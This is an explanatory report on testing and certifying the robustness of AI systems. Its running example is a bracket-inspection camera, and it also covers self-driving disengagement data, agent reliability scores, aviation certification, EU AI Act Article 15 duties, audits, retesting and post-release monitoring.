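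The next test covers the whole production line, where a mechanical arm pushes rejected brackets off the belt. Suppose the belt moves at 0.5 metres per second and the arm is timed to receive each decision after 0.1 seconds. If a busy computer takes 0.3 seconds, a cracked bracket will already be 10 cm past the arm, which may push off the next bracket instead. The camera's decision was correct, so testing its decisions alone would not reveal the fault. The testers can find it by mixing marked, cracked brackets into a full-speed run, varying the light and checking which brackets end up in the reject bin.

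People can also be part of such a failure. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current and the technician follows it, although no single component appears to have failed.

### Light outside the tested range

Suppose the factory finds a full year of light records before the release. They show changes of up to 18% on winter mornings, when low sun reaches the belt. The meter had run for only a month, in another season, so it did not record these changes. The passing results remain valid for changes of up to 10%, but they do not cover the full range at the site.

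The testers also can't assume that the flip rate will rise gradually when the light increases by more than 10%, because bright areas saturate. A scratch at brightness level 220 on metal at 230 is still visible with 10% more light, when the levels are 242 and 253, but it disappears with 18% more, when both reach the limit of 255.

The factory could retest the camera over the wider range. If the testers draw brightness levels evenly from 18% below nominal to 18% above, 56% of the cases will fall in the range the camera has already passed. Flip rates of 0.6% inside that range and 1.4% outside it would average 0.96%, so the camera would seem to pass even though it exceeds the limit at the brightness levels that prompted the retest. The ISO/IEC draft requires testers to evaluate each part of the domain against its own threshold, which would prevent this.

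A restricted release is also possible. A light meter beside the lamp could send brackets to the inspector whenever brightness is more than 9% from nominal, which leaves one percentage point for the meter's own error. If that happens 4% of the time, the inspector gets 200 extra brackets on an average day, but most would come during sunny hours. At 5,000 brackets in 16 hours, the line makes about 310 an hour, so two sunny hours would send the inspector more than 600. The factory would need extra inspectors on those mornings, or would have to stop the line. The testers would also need to check how reliably the meter triggers the handover, since safety would depend on the meter as well as the camera.

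Fitting a blind to the window is probably cheaper. If it keeps the changes within 10% without altering the nominal light, the existing results apply to the site again. A reasonable decision would be to fit the blind, release the camera with the meter in place, and remove the restriction if a full winter of readings stays within the range.

### Self-driving cars on public roads

Tests of self-driving cars in California show that field trial results can be hard to interpret. Companies that test there report disengagements, occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 of them from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox, covering December 2017 to November 2019.

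A count of disengagements means little without the distance driven. A company with 100 disengagements in a million miles has one every 10,000 miles, while a company with 20 in 50,000 miles has one every 2,500. Pan and colleagues therefore modelled the expected number in month t as

mileage · exp(α + βt),

with separate values of α and β for each company. A negative β means that disengagements per mile are falling.

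Waymo's disengagements fell by about 2% a month (β = −0.021), or almost 40% over two years. The monthly counts had about twice the variance expected if disengagements occurred independently, and correcting for this raises the standard error from 0.011 to 0.016. The 95% interval then runs from a fall of 5% a month to a rise of 1%, so the improvement may have been real, but these data do not establish it. Without the correction, it would have looked fairly convincing. After the same correction, Cruise and Pony AI still showed a decline, and Zoox showed no clear trend.

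Even a clear decline in disengagements would not show whether a car can drive without supervision, because a company can reduce them by choosing easier roads or telling its drivers to intervene less often. The monthly totals also combine the effects of disturbed inputs, such as glare or a dirty sensor, with those of routes and drivers' habits. To separate these effects, a company would have to record the weather, the state of the sensors and the software version for every mile, including miles without a disengagement. If it records these only for disengagements, nobody can tell whether disengagements are more common in rain or the cars drove in rain a lot.

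### Minimum scores for agents

Companies that rely on a single reliability score when deploying agents can miss a serious weakness. Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall score by averaging three others: consistency, robustness and predictability, which measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. An agent with scores of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.95 averages 0.80, as does one that scores 0.80 on all three. But the first might fail half of the tasks it normally completes when customers reword them. Setting a minimum for each score, instead of only for the average, would exclude that agent.

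Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average altogether. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still score well, so they treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint. Their safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations),

where severity is 0.25 for minor violations, 0.5 for moderate ones and 1 for serious ones. This score can hide a difference too. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a serious violation in 1% of them. A company that can tolerate misplaced files but not deleted databases has to look at the two factors separately.

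The minimum should be higher for an agent that acts alone. Suppose an agent makes a wrong booking in 2% of cases, and an employee who approves each booking catches nine out of ten mistakes. Customers receive a wrong booking in 0.2% of cases. Without the employee, the agent would have to make a tenth as many mistakes to do as well. This comparison holds only if the employee keeps catching nine out of ten mistakes, which becomes less likely as mistakes get rarer and approval becomes a habit.

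### Certification in aviation

Aviation has much stricter targets than any of these examples. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot establish such a rate, because the usual rule would require three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 34 years with 10,000 aircraft constantly in the air.

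Certification relies heavily on evidence about how engineers specified, designed and checked a system. Machine learning makes that evidence harder to produce. Delseny and colleagues point out that a trained model's behavior depends largely on data, whereas conventional software follows written instructions. Learning also involves chance, so two training runs can produce different models. A reviewer can trace a line of ordinary code to the requirement it implements, but cannot trace an individual weight in a neural network this way.

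Delseny and colleagues limited their analysis to models that finish learning before they enter service, which they consider a reasonable first step. This restriction also makes a robustness claim much easier to maintain, because the model in the aircraft is the one the engineers tested. The researchers want new certification practices to develop as the existing standards did, carefully and by agreement among engineers, regulators and subject specialists.

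European rules were still being developed in September 2026. When developers demonstrated cockpit AI systems in Cologne, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, was moving towards requirements specific to each domain. That seems sensible, since a warning system for pilots and a program that helps with certification paperwork face different disturbances and fail with different consequences.

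### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Robustness is also becoming a legal duty in the EU. Under *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, high-risk AI systems must be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks to an "appropriate level", and must stay that way for their whole lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Suppliers may provide this resilience through backups and fail-safe plans. They must also protect their systems against attacks, including adversarial examples.

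Article 15 requires suppliers to declare accuracy levels and measures in the instructions for use, but it sets no numerical threshold and specifies no set of perturbations to test. Article 13 adds that the instructions must give the level of robustness against which the supplier tested the system, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level.

The duty covers only high-risk systems, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) emphasises. These include certain safety components of regulated products and the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The bracket camera would probably not count if its maker intended it only for ordinary quality control. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, states that "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations" are not a safety function. The camera might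 count if its stated purpose were to prevent injuries from broken brackets.

The amendment also postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring them into line. The exemption for existing systems could give some suppliers a reason to put off improvements. The amendment also covers aviation, where the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain rules on AI safety components.

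One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. A supplier that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. To count as harmonised, a standard must be requested by the EU and listed in its Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

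The robustness standard is further off. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to fill the gap, which refers to a draft that covers accuracy and robustness together. But on its *AI trustworthiness framework* page, the German standards body DIN lists a separate part on robustness as a project that began only on 4 August 2026.

Even a finished standard may leave suppliers to work out much of the testing themselves. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the right test depends on the use, the data and the model, and that the planned standards are too general to offer suitable options for each case. Roth and colleagues object that the Act, as they read it, assumes that every requirement has a measure that captures it accurately, and that changing a system to satisfy the measure will not harm its overall performance. The second assumption is doubtful because robust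 training often reduces accuracy. When suppliers modify a system to pass a test it failed, they could reduce the risk of harming its overall performance by repeating all their performance tests, not only that one.

Owotogbe and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaking the rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A supplier that has written a specific claim and kept its test records should be better able to defend its idea of an "appropriate" level of robustness than one that has only a high accuracy score.

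### What auditors need

A test measures how a system behaves under particular conditions. An auditor has to judge whether the available tests are enough to support the claim, and that depends on the auditor's access to the system. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. Black-box access lets the auditor only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal calculations, which a gradient search or a proof generally requires. Outside-the-box access covers code, data, documents and the developer's own test results. An auditor with only black-box access could measure the bracket camera's flip rate, but could not find out whether the supplier had repeated a failed test until it passed.

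Owotogbe and colleagues searched 2,890 records, kept 74 studies, and derived from them 43 requirements for an auditing framework. They then surveyed 128 practitioners, who each rated every requirement. About 81% of the 5,504 ratings expressed agreement or strong agreement. The researchers classed 41 requirements as strongly supported and the other two as supported.

Such agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the requirements are deliberately general and few professionals would object to an audit defining its scope or documenting its limits. Respondents were asked whether the requirements seemed relevant and practical. As the researchers acknowledge, nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow them find more problems.

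The 586 written comments may be more useful than the ratings, because they produced a requirement that the literature review had missed. The requirement concerns components that someone else controls, such as a model that a company rents over the internet. The owner may update the model overnight, and the company's test results would then apply only to the old system.

### Retesting after a change

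Which tests need repeating after a release depends on what has changed.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New lens, sensor or lamp | Field measurements, and matched pairs photographed with the new equipment |
| Lower numerical precision or a different software library | A comparison of the old and new versions on the same inputs, then any claim with little margin |
| Retrained or replaced model | Every claim, including those about changes that must alter the output |
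| New type of product, user or site | Field measurements and every claim, on inputs from the new domain |
| New instructions, tools or documents for an agent | Every task that the change could affect |

Changes in numerical precision are easy to overlook because the model's purpose and training stay the same. Engineers often store a network's weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and a new processor may add numbers in a different order. Either change can move a score from just above a decision boundary to just below it. The ISO/IEC draft recommends statistical tests to check that the deployed version still meets the thresholds.

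Suppose the supplier of the bracket camera makes such a change, and the two versions disagree on 0.3% of photographs, both at nominal brightness and at other levels. In the new version, a decision can flip between two photographs of a bracket only if it also flipped in the old version or if the versions disagree about at least one of the photographs. The new flip rate is therefore at most

0.6% + 0.3% + 0.3% = 1.2%.

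The true rate could be much lower, but this bound is above the limit of 1%, so the old version's pass does not carry over to the new version. If the old version had passed by a wider margin, with a flip rate of 0.1%, the same calculation would have given a bound of 0.7%, and the supplier might have avoided a full retest after allowing for the uncertainty in all three figures.

Models that keep learning after deployment change without anyone installing a new version. The draft requires testers to assess them on both new and old data. This would reveal, for example, if a camera had learned to inspect a new type of bracket but forgotten how to inspect the previous one. Pan and colleagues would treat each lasting update a system makes to itself as a new version that needs approval.

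### Monitoring after release

The conditions can also change while the system stays the same. Under the draft, operators must regularly collect data that represent current use and check them against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. Inputs are usually the easiest thing to check. For example, the factory's light meter can show that brightness has left the tested range before anyone knows whether the camera has made a mistake.

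Checking the outputs requires test cases with known answers. The factory could send 20 brackets with known cracks past the camera each day. If the camera's miss rate has risen to 5%, it has a 95% chance of missing at least one bracket within three days. But a camera that still misses only 0.3% would also miss at least one in about a sixth of three-day periods, and staff may start to ignore the alarm. If the factory waits for two misses before raising the alarm, false alarms fall to about one period in 70, but the chance of catching the faulty camera in the first three days drops to 81%. The choice depends on how much harm a false alarm and a delay would each do. The factory should also replace the 20 brackets periodically, because the camera may still recognise those cracks after it has begun to miss others.

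The response to an alarm should be proportional to the danger. Pan and colleagues suggest responses ranging from extra logging, to pausing the system or asking a person to confirm its actions, to isolating it completely. For the bracket camera, one missed crack might justify sending the day's brackets back for inspection. Several might justify stopping the line until the testers have repeated the original tests.
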